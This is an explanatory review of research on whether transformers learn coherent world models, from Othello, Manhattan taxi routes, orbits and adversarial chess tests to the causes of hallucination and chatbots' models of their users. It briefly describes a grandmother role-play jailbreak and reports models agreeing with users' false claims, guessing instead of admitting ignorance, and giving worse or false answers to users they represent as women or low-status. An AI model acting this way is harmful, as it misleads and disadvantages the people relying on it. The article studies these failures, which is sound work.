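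The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and computes

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B(q_1,q_2)\cap(\hat C(s_1)\setminus\hat C(s_2))|}{|B(q_1,q_2)|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|\hat B(s_1,s_2)\cap(C(q_1)\setminus C(q_2))|}{|\hat B(s_1,s_2)|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of differences made by the network that are real. In the corridor, RLR leads to position 2 and RR to position 3. The boundary between these positions, up to a length of four tokens, contains RR, LRRR and RLRR. Suppose a network accepts RR only after RLR, but accepts the two longer continuations after both sequences. It makes one of the three real differences and no false ones, so its recall is one third and its precision is 1.

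The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state, such as RRL and RLR, which both end at position 2. The network should accept the same continuations after both. A pair scores 0 if the researchers find a continuation that the network accepts after only one of them, and 1 if they find none. The compression score is the average over many pairs.

Neither test is enough alone. The random Connect Four player treats all sequences alike, so it would have a perfect compression score and a distinction recall of zero.

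### The streets of Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and wrote out routes as lists of compass directions. Their street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They made three training sets, which ranged from 2.9 million to 91 million routes. The first contained shortest routes, the second contained shortest routes on maps with distances randomly altered to imitate traffic, and the third contained random walks. They trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on these sets. The network they analysed for shortest routes has 89.3 million weights, and the other two have 1.5 billion each.

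The networks produced a valid route for 96% to 99% of new pairs of start and end points. The first network found the shortest route in 97% of cases. A linear probe could usually identify which intersection a route had reached.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
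| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks distinguishes between states almost perfectly, but for half of the states it treats two routes to the same place differently. The other two networks do badly on every test except next-turn prediction and the probe.

The researchers tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes. They kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever they could. Where a route took a turn that doesn't exist, they added the false street that let the route continue for longest. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added random errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the drawing was much closer to Manhattan, so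 occasional mistakes on a correct map would not explain these distortions.

The flaws mattered once a driver had to leave the planned route. The researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones that still left a way to reach the destination. With detours at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. It was 8% with detours at 10% of turns, and zero at 50%. For the random-walk network, the share was still 97% when half of the turns were detours, and 74% when three quarters were. With detours at three quarters of turns, the share fell to 51% if each detour was the legal turn that the network rated least likely instead of a random one.

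These figures are strong evidence against the networks trained on shortest routes. The evidence against the random-walk network is weaker than its compression score suggests, because that score depends heavily on the probability threshold. With a threshold of one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, its compression rises to 0.79, while distinction precision stays at 1.00 and recall at 0.97. At one in a million, compression reaches 0.99 but recall drops to 0.11. The shortest-route networks have poor distinction scores at every threshold the researchers tried.

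A later reanalysis, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), points to a more specific fault in a taxi network. It kept pairs of routes to the same intersection fixed and moved the destination farther away, which lengthened the continuations. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the correct intersection could be read from the network's activations in 99.8% of conditions. The network therefore usually started from the correct location but lost track of its position along the way. A low compression score may reflect unreliable updating over a long trip as well as any errors in the map itself.

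Training also affects how coherent the internal map is. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression and more robust rerouting in a small transformer trained to predict several tokens ahead, though it tested rerouting with detours at only 1% of turns. All of these networks learned from routes alone. They show that a network can give accurate directions and do well on a probe while its map is incoherent. They don't show how often this happens in large language models of late 2026, which also learn from maps, written descriptions and computer code.

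### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to problems unrelated to planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether what a transformer learns when trained to predict orbits is more like Kepler's description or Newton's law.

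They trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predicted positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. To find out what produced these predictions, the researchers used what they call an inductive-bias probe. This probe examines how a network learns, whereas the probes described so far read its activations. The idea is that many rules fit any small set of examples, so the rule a network learns from them reveals what it treats as similar.

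In a world with a finite number of states, the researchers gave each state a random label, 0 or 1. They trained the network a little further on 100 labelled sequences, recorded the labels it predicted for other sequences, and started again from the original network with new random labels. After 100 rounds, they compared the predictions. Two sequences that lead to the same state should have received the same label every time, while two that lead to different states should often have received different labels. For orbits, where the state consists of masses, relative positions and velocities, the researchers replaced the labels with simple functions of the state and compared the network with a reference model that had direct access to the state.

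The orbit network did poorly. It often made similar predictions for planets in very different states, and different predictions for planets in nearly the same state. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. They fed the predicted forces to a program that searches for a formula that fits. The correct law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. From five different samples of solar systems, the program recovered five different laws, none of them correct. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part. The same procedure found the correct law all five times when it used predictions from a reference model with access to the true state, so the search program was not to blame.

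In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals are no more related than any other two. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A network cannot compute distances or forces without accurate positions.

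Liu and colleagues trained small transformers directly on the coordinates, adding noise to keep errors from building up. A network given the last 100 positions developed an almost perfect linear representation of the ellipse, including its long and short axes ($R^2$ about 0.998), but a less exact one of the force (about 0.9). A network given only the last two positions showed the reverse pattern, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the force. Its accurate representation of the force was to be expected, however, because a network can hardly predict the third position from two without computing something close to the acceleration. Predictions were more accurate with the longer history, so training for accuracy alone does not favour Newton's model over Kepler's.

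The original network still fails the test, but the reply limits what that failure shows. An inductive-bias probe tests for one world model that researchers specify in advance, so a network that fails the test for Newton's model may still have Kepler's.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three commercial reasoning models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the orbits of planets in five solar systems, with the force given at 10 of 450 time steps, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the test measured whether the models would recognise gravity unprompted, not whether they could apply Newton's law when asked.

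### Many small rules in Othello-GPT

Vafa and colleagues applied their 2024 tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random legal games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. When researchers replaced 10% of the championship-trained model's moves with other legal ones, only 5% of its games remained valid. Strong players visit a narrow range of positions and avoid bad moves even when they are legal, so their games are a poor source for learning the rules.

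According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, even the random-game version computes the board with many separate rules, each covering a small part of it, rather than as a programmer would. This interim report came from a group in a 2024 training programme run by Neel Nanda, who had helped to find the linear board representation. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning that they belong to that player. The rule is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the other player. The network then reaches the correct board only in later layers, where other rules outweigh the mistake.

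The group found similar specialisation in how the network gets from the board to a move. There are 1,036 local patterns of discs that can make a move legal. In three of the network's layers, individual neurons that each promote a single move detected about 75% of these patterns almost without error. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because corners, for example, are never legal in the first few moves and become more likely later. The group's best guess was that Othello-GPT uses only such heuristics, though it could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

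Commenters on the report doubted that "heuristics" and "algorithm" are as different as this suggests. When a computer runs an ordinary program for finding legal moves, it also performs many local checks. If those checks all happened at once, as many do in a transformer, they might look like unrelated rules. The network's eight layers are also too few to update an Othello board move by move, which can take up to 60 steps. It also can't start from the previous turn's finished board, because it completes that board only in late layers, too late for the early layers to use it on the next move.

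Vafa and colleagues used the inductive-bias probe to test how a transformer trained on Othello handles new tasks. It was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect), and worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84), especially boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to write out the board, the boards were often wrong in places but still gave the right set of legal moves, so the networks had kept enough of the board for the task they had learned. Training on the game also helped with other questions about the board when more examples were available. For example, a transformer judged which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy after this training and 75.4% without it.

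### Forcing illegal moves in chess

Compression scores depend on a threshold, and random detours may miss a network's weak points. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) replaced both with an opponent that searches for those weak points. They call a network sound if its chosen next move is legal after every possible legal sequence, so one counterexample proves that a network is not sound.

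They trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million weights, on written records of chess games from random legal play, humans or chess engines. An opponent that made only legal moves then played white against each network. The strongest opponent looked one move ahead and chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Each match began from one of 1,000 ten-move openings in the training data.

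None of the 24 networks was sound. On ordinary test games, those trained on the largest collections chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. But one of these, trained in the standard way on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 97.2% of its matches against the strongest opponent. A network trained on 16 million human games failed in a little under 40% of matches, because it steered play towards familiar positions. When Balogh and Jelasity started with random legal moves instead, its failure rate rose to 66.7% after 20 moves and 86.4% after 60. Many networks also broke down suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in training.

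Networks often made illegal moves even when the board could be read from their activations. In another set of matches, the opponent tried to make a linear board probe fail. For the networks trained on the largest collections, more than four in five of the illegal moves in these matches were also illegal on the board that the probe read, so in most cases the activations contained the correct information and the network still broke the rules. Training a network to represent the board in addition to predicting moves made almost no difference.

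Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board read by the probe plays no causal role in most of their networks. This may go too far, because they read the board from the last layer, where a network that had used it earlier would already have turned it into scores for moves. The successful edits to Othello-GPT began in the middle layers. The illegal moves are conclusive for these networks regardless of which layer the probe reads. The attack needs only the probabilities a network gives to moves, so one could try it on larger models, but how often it would succeed against a language model of late 2026 is unknown.

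### Seats, pulleys and conversations

Few of these tests have a counterpart for general-purpose language models, and the existing ones used models that are now old. Vafa and colleagues gave eight models from 2023 and 2024 a puzzle about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. The researchers then gave each model pairs of clue sets that allowed the same arrangements, and asked whether a further statement could be true. GPT-4 answered consistently for 21% of these pairs, and the most consistent model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, did so for 53%.

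Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, used a test from the psychology of mechanical reasoning. They described pulley systems in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams, and asked GPT-4, GPT-4 Vision, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus for each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. Between 23% and 26% of the models' answers were exactly right, compared with 20% for guessing among the five true values. Their estimates still rose with the true value, mainly because they rose with the number of pulleys. This heuristic often works, since systems with more pulleys tend to have a greater mechanical advantage, but the researchers had added pulleys that only redirect the rope.

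In a second study, the models had to choose between a working system and one with the same parts placed at random. They were right 80.7% of the time on average, although their explanations sometimes relied on invented differences, such as a larger number of pulleys. In the harder third study, the parts of the broken system were connected but passed no force to the weight. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were right in 50.8% of cases, no better than chance. The models apparently represented a system well enough to notice disorder but not to follow a force through it. They saw only the code for each drawing, so it is unclear whether they failed to reconstruct the drawing or to reason about it.

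Conversations are closer to everyday use. *PRAGWORLD*, by Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, tested whether models keep track of the situation two speakers describe, such as who left which fruit in the garage. The researchers made small edits to the conversations, such as changing "he didn't" to "he did", and counted a model as right only if it answered the question correctly for the original and every edited version. On the conversations edited by hand, the best models met this standard 49% of the time, although they answered 74% to 79% of the original questions correctly. The study covered GPT-3.5 and nine open models with at most 16 billion weights, so it is weak evidence about the largest models, even those of its own time.

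### No model, heuristics or partial models?

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models have no proper world models. He defines a world model as a stable internal record of things in some part of the world, which the system can update as they change. A chess program has one because a programmer gave it a data structure for the board, but nobody can point to such a structure in a language model. ChatGPT could explain that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but then made that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3 to make illegal moves after only four and six moves. Marcus considers Othello the only solid case in which a network maintains and uses a full model of even modest complexity.

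This argument has a gap, because an illegal move does not prove that a network lacks a representation of the board. In the chess experiments, Balogh and Jelasity's networks made illegal moves while a probe could still read a board on which those moves were illegal. Such moves do support Marcus's practical complaint that one cannot rely on a language model to apply what it can state.

Melanie Mitchell is more cautious in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. She and her collaborators tried to disprove the linear board representation in Othello-GPT and failed, and she accepts that the network has this representation and uses it. But she thinks a world model should also be compact and easy to use for new questions, such as how to play on a ten-by-ten board. On this view, Othello-GPT resembles Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well by adding circles upon circles. Mitchell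 concludes that there is no strong evidence yet for abstract world models in language models, and suggests that people may form them because they cannot memorise as many specific rules as language models can.

Heuristics do not fully explain how neural networks play chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network of the chess engine Leela represents its own best future moves, and that its choice of move depends on these representations in some positions. Leela is a transformer, but it receives the board directly and was not trained on text.

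A third view is that networks have partial, local world models, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect of general-purpose language models. This view fits the experiments best. Othello-GPT passes the coherence tests after training on random games but fails them after training on championship games. The taxi network can represent the right intersection at one point in a trip but not later. This view is also compatible with much of what Mitchell says, because "heuristics" describes how a network computes a state, while "world model" describes what it represents. Othello-GPT's many small rules produce a board, and editing that board changes its predictions. Whether this counts as a world model depends partly on the definition, but experiments can test whether the network can use the board for a new task, and the results so far are mixed.

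The most recent commercial models in these studies date from 2025, and language models' results in mathematics during 2026 show that these failures are not a limit on what such models can do. But a computer-checked proof is correct whether or not the model that found it has a coherent picture of anything else. A model that can prove theorems might still represent a street correctly on routes that reach it from the north and incorrectly on routes that reach it from the south. Correcting the street for one route would then leave the other wrong.

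## When does an error or a bias come from the internal model?

A language model may give one wrong answer because its world model is wrong, and another because it guessed or agreed with the user. Correcting the world model would help only with the first. A single wrong answer rarely reveals its cause, but different causes lead to different patterns in the model's answers to further questions.

### Five sources of one wrong answer

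Suppose somebody asks a language model for the capital of Australia and it answers Sydney instead of Canberra. The mistake could come from at least five sources.

- **A false world model.** The network represents Sydney as the seat of government.
- **Several inconsistent world models.** The network has representations that disagree, and the prompt decides which one it uses. Sydney might come up in a conversation about travel and Canberra in one about parliament.
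- **A correct world model that the output ignores.** The network represents Canberra as the capital, but the answer follows something else, such as the strong association between "Australia" and "Sydney".
- **Training that rewards guessing or pleasing.** The network has no reliable information and names a famous city anyway, or it agrees with a user who has already suggested Sydney.
- **Surface causes.** The program that picks tokens at random, according to their probabilities, may pick "Sydney" although "Canberra" was more probable. The way a text is cut into tokens can also cause errors, though mostly in tasks such as counting letters.

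To help tell these apart, one can rephrase the question, translate it, read the activations, or set a different task that depends on the same fact, such as asking where a new ambassador to Australia should look for a flat.

| Source | Rephrasing | Translation | Flat for the ambassador | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False world model | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney |
| Inconsistent world models | Sydney if the context stays similar | May change | Often Canberra | Depends on the prompt |
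| Correct but ignored | May change if the wording weakens the association | May change | Canberra, if this task uses the representation | Canberra |
| Guessing | Varies, unless one guess is obvious | Varies likewise | Another guess | No clear answer |
| Pleasing | Whatever the user suggests | Whatever the user suggests | Whatever the user suggests | Possibly Canberra |
| Random sampling | Usually Canberra | Usually Canberra | Usually Canberra | Canberra |

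An error can have more than one source. A network that has learned in training to please users may represent Canberra as Australia's capital and still answer Sydney. A network might also answer Sydney every time because it is such an obvious guess, so a repeated mistake is not always a sign of a false world model. Trying a different task is usually the most informative check for anyone without access to the weights. A probe that reads the activations can find information that the network does not use, so it is less direct evidence than it seems.

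### Fragmented models or poor fine-tuning?

In *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, Manheim (2023) argued that several faults of language models, including self-contradiction, social bias and hallucination (confidently producing plausible falsehoods), partly share one cause. The training text comes from people with different knowledge, purposes and prejudices. To predict it, a network has to form many implicit models, both of subjects such as physics and of how different people talk about them. It then switches between these models as the context changes.

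People switch models too. A biologist thinking about a hormone's effect on a patient does not work through the underlying chemistry. But Manheim thinks that people mostly know which model they are using and when they are guessing, while language models switch without clear boundaries. In Manheim's example, a language model asked about the kinetic energy of a bludger, a flying ball in the Harry Potter books, may mix real physics with fiction. Manheim explains made-up citations in a similar way. When the preceding text calls for a journal reference, the network produces one that fits, whether or not the article exists.

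Many writers of the training text were prejudiced, and the network learns a weighted mixture of their outlooks without cleanly separating the careful writers from the others. Developers then fine-tune the network, training it further on selected examples or ratings. Manheim argues that this makes some outlooks less likely to appear but does not erase them. A user can sometimes bring them back by asking the chatbot to play a role, such as a kindly grandmother who talks about forbidden subjects.

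A commenter on the post thought that fine-tuning explained these faults better. The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score highly with that network. The commenter pointed out that it was hard to make GPT overtly racist but easy to get false statements from it, a difference that would be hard to explain if the network simply could not keep its implicit models apart. The commenter suggested that developers had trained it to attempt an answer because rewarding "I don't know" might lead it to say that every time, and that one unlucky token could also commit it to continuing a mistake. The commenter also thought that GPT-3.5 had clearly placed the bludger in the Harry Potter universe.

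Manheim replied that language models do have world models, but as many fragments, and agreed that this does not explain everything. Manheim said that producing one token at a time also contributes to hallucination, and suspected that choosing each one by looking 50 tokens ahead would mostly eliminate it. On racism, Manheim thought fine-tuning had in effect put huge penalties on certain words and phrases. Careful training might also remove racist modes of thinking, but Manheim was not sure it had.

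Neither side offered measurements. Manheim's contrast between language models and people may also overrate people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave both everyday reasoning problems and found that changing a single word could raise or lower the accuracy of both, even when the two versions of a problem seemed to need the same world model.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January). The model seems to have been guessing, because a network that represented one false birthday would probably have repeated it.

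Their mathematical argument shows that such errors can arise even if the training text contains no mistakes. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Suppose we mix valid statements and random errors in equal parts and use the network's own probabilities to sort them, accepting a statement as valid if its probability exceeds $1/|E|$. Call the share that this procedure sorts wrongly $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The share of errors in the text that the network generates then satisfies

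$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration by comparing how often statements above the threshold occur in the network's own output and in the training text. Ordinary training on text keeps $\delta$ small, because if $\delta$ were large, rescaling the network's probabilities would improve its predictions.

Suppose a network has no information about somebody's birthday, and "I don't know" never appears as an answer to such questions in the training text. The network cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is about one half and nearly every date it generates will be wrong. A related result applies to facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays there do, we should expect a network to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage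 of training.

The second part of the argument explains why later training does not remove these errors. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

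$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is more than zero only if $p>t$. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points.

This supports the commenter's point about incentives. Human ratings can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that they prefer answers that agree with them. But the errors begin before fine-tuning. The bound applies to networks that have only learned to predict text, and GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

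The bound also makes Manheim's suggestion about looking further ahead less promising, because the bound holds for any probability distribution over whole answers, however the network produces them. Looking further ahead might help a system detect that "I don't know" is more probable than any particular date, but it cannot supply a date the network never learned.

For arbitrary facts, then, hallucination requires neither a false world model nor a fragmented one. A network may represent its uncertainty accurately by spreading probability over many dates, but the sampling program still prints one of them. Kalai and colleagues also allow for other causes. A network may repeat misconceptions from its training text, which could give it a false world model, or it may be poorly suited to a task. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. Tokenisation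 made the task harder, because the network receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", instead of separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, overcame this by spelling the word letter by letter, and counted one D.

### Mistakes that survive rephrasing

Repeated mistakes are more likely than random guesses to come from a false world model. *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) found that GPT-4o made the same mistakes across different phrasings of a question and different languages. But substantially different prompts that relied on the same information often produced inconsistent results.

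Neither random sampling nor guessing without a preferred answer could produce such stable mistakes. A single false world model would explain the stability, but it should also produce matching mistakes on different tasks. The overall pattern best fits Manheim's fragments, with GPT-4o using one fragment across many wordings and languages and another when the task changes. The pattern could also arise if GPT-4o had a coherent world model but used it only for some tasks. The experiment measured only behaviour, so its results cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

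Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, collect similar cases and conclude that the evidence does not justify economists treating a model's errors as noise around an accurate world model. One model could reliably compute $(9/5)x+32$, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not $(7/5)x+31$. Another correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote poems that broke it. Networks trained on sentences of the form "A is B" could fail to answer questions that needed "B is A". This last failure suggests how a model can give inconsistent answers about one fact in two tasks. If training stores the fact in only one direction, the model has to rely on something else when a question needs the other direction. The examples come from older models, so they illustrate possible patterns of error, not how often they occur in late 2026.

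A network can also learn contradictory information directly from its training text. The blog post *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* describes GPT models that had learned both a mountain's correct height and an outdated one. The prompt can affect which height the models give.

In other cases, the prompt changes which situation the network assumes. The LessWrong post *was barack obama still serving as president in december* describes a test in which GPT-4.1 was asked whether the people ruling Germany on the 7th of December were Nazis, without being given a year. The model gave "yes" a probability of 100%, but only 20% when the date was changed to the 12th. The attack on Pearl Harbor took place on 7 December 1941, so the date probably made the model assume that year. These answers don't require contradictory beliefs about German history, because the question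 is ambiguous. To show that a network's world models conflict, a test has to change the prompt while keeping the situation fixed.

Different models also often make the same mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that even seemingly idiosyncratic errors recurred across the language models it tested. In one problem, the correct answer is that the soup gets colder, but neither the models nor the people in the study gave it. Shared errors are unlikely to come from random sampling, but they do not establish that the models share a false world model, because models trained on similar text may also learn the same shortcuts.

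### What the network represents and what it answers

When a user supplies a false answer and the model repeats it, the correct answer may still be present in the activations. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3 (70 billion weights) and Gemma-3 (27 billion) in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. One prompt stated that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital. The factual questions were ones that the models answered correctly when the prompt contained no false claim, so the weights could supply the right answer.

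The models wrote out some reasoning before giving a final answer. To find out what the network was representing meanwhile, the researchers took a vector from its activations and inserted it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present in the vector. They call such a representation a belief, and measure its dominance over a stretch of generated text $g$ by

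$$\text{BD}(g,b)=\frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_i\sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell,b)$$

Here $h_i^\ell$ is the vector at position $i$ and layer $\ell$, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\psi$ is 1 if the answer $b$ can be recovered from the vector and 0 otherwise. In practice they used only a range of middle and upper layers and the positions where at least one of the two competing answers appeared. They then subtracted the false answer's dominance from the true answer's. The table gives the median difference, which is positive when the true answer dominates.

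| What the prompt contains | Gemma-3 | Llama-3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer, mentioned in an unrelated sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, attributed to an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, attributed to a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The difference was usually negative when the final answer was false and positive when it was true. If the models had kept representing Paris and written "New York" only to please the user, the difference should have stayed positive when they gave the false answer. The false claim had therefore changed the represented answer as well as the output. Whether the network "has" the right answer in such a case depends on whether one examines its weights, which can supply Paris in another context, or its activations,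 which in this context mostly encode New York.

A vector that encodes New York might only reflect that the passage discusses New York, so the researchers also tested whether such vectors affect the answer. While the model reasoned, they repeatedly added a vector encoding the answer it had not chosen. This moved the scores of the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% by chance. They counted any shift in that direction, even if the final answer stayed the same. The results show that these representations influence the answer, but not that they determine it.

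In Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks, by contrast, the activations often still encoded the correct board when the network chose an illegal move. Asking a model what it believes is no substitute for measuring its activations. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) found mismatches between what language models stated and how they then acted, and the models' performance on the task did not predict these mismatches well.

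### Right answers from wrong intermediate states

An investigation that starts from wrong answers can miss faults in a world model, because a faulty model sometimes gives the right answer. In *CIVWORLDBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. The game program records everything, including facts that players cannot see, such as how aggressive each computer-controlled civilisation is. The researchers gave eleven language models written reports of a game's history and asked them to forecast its future, infer the hidden facts and predict what would happen if somebody edited the saved game.

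A model could forecast well and still infer hidden traits poorly. GLM-5.3 made the best forecasts of quantities such as military strength, covering 53% of the distance between a trend-based forecast and the estimated ceiling, but it did slightly worse than chance at ranking civilisations by hidden traits. GPT-5.6 Sol covered only 39% of that distance but was the best at the ranking task.

The models had more difficulty forecasting the effects of edits to the saved game. Most predicted the direction of an edit's effect better than chance, but nearly all estimated its size so badly that predicting no effect would have been more accurate. Their forecasts also tended to change about as much after a placebo edit, which had almost no effect, as after a real one. A model that extrapolates trends well may therefore contain little information about what causes them.

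In a further test, the researchers asked five of the models to predict intermediate states as well as the final outcome, either by filling in a table of these states before answering or by writing a program to simulate the game. In 4.7% to 9.5% of the predictions compared, the final answer beat a simple reference forecast but the intermediate states did not. Some of these cases may be luck, since the game is partly random. A model that filled in a table may also have based its answer on something other than the states it wrote down. This is less likely with the simulations, because the same program produced both the intermediate states and the final answer. Models with better intermediate predictions also tended to predict the effects of edits better, though five models are too few to establish a general link.

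These percentages describe predictions that the models wrote out, not states read from their activations. But they show why correcting a model's wrong answers is not enough to correct its world model. If a wrong state happened to produce a right forecast, the error would go unnoticed until a different question depended on that state.

### A chatbot's model of its user

It can also be hard to tell whether a social bias comes from a network's internal model of the user. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) conjectured that chatbots form an internal model of the person they are talking to. Such a model would be easier to notice in Portuguese, because speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they address. ChatGPT addressed one user in the masculine, even while helping her choose clothes for a formal event, and switched to the feminine when she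 mentioned a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledged that word statistics alone could produce this switch and that they had not tested their conjecture. They proposed a dashboard that would show users what the system had inferred about them.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a dashboard for a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. They looked for the model's representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no suitable collection of real conversations with labelled users, so they used language models to generate thousands of them, each with a specified kind of user. They then added the beginning of a sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", to each conversation and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token. The best probe for each attribute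 was right on 94% to 98% of the conversations held back from training.

To change an attribute, they added a vector to the activations in ten layers while the model wrote its answer. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, pushing the attribute in opposite directions, and asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the attributes.

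| Attribute | Best accuracy of the reading probes | Pairs that GPT-4 matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 97% |

GPT-4 would have matched half of the pairs by chance. Matching only requires a noticeable difference between two answers, which may be as harmless as a change of tone. The vectors in the last column come from a second set of probes, trained at the end of the user's message. These probes steered the answers better than the reading probes but read the attributes slightly less accurately.

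Some of the changes were harmful. When Chen and colleagues asked how to travel to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the network's representation of the user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot falsely said there were no direct flights. A participant in their user study who asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives got an eight-day one after setting the status to low.

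Nineteen people tried the dashboard. After six messages, it was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all messages, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Nearly half of the participants noticed biased answers. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female. The gender reading was wrong about him but matched the chatbot's behaviour, which suggests that the probe had picked up something the network was using.

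That man's problem came from a false model of the user, and correcting that model could help. But one woman got better answers after she set her gender to male. The network gave worse answers to users it represented as women, so representing her more accurately would not have removed this bias. Correcting a bias may therefore require changing how the network uses a representation, even when the representation is accurate.

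The probe accuracies are weaker evidence of a user model than they look. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes judging a probe by how much it improves on predictions from simple features of the input. When Garg retested the probes from the dashboard study, the wording of the conversations alone predicted the users' attributes almost as well as the activations did. This is unsurprising, since Chen and colleagues had asked for conversations that reflected those attributes. High accuracy on these conversations can't establish that the network has a user model, though Garg's result does not show that it lacks one. This problem affects the steering experiments less, because the answers changed while the text of the conversation stayed the same.

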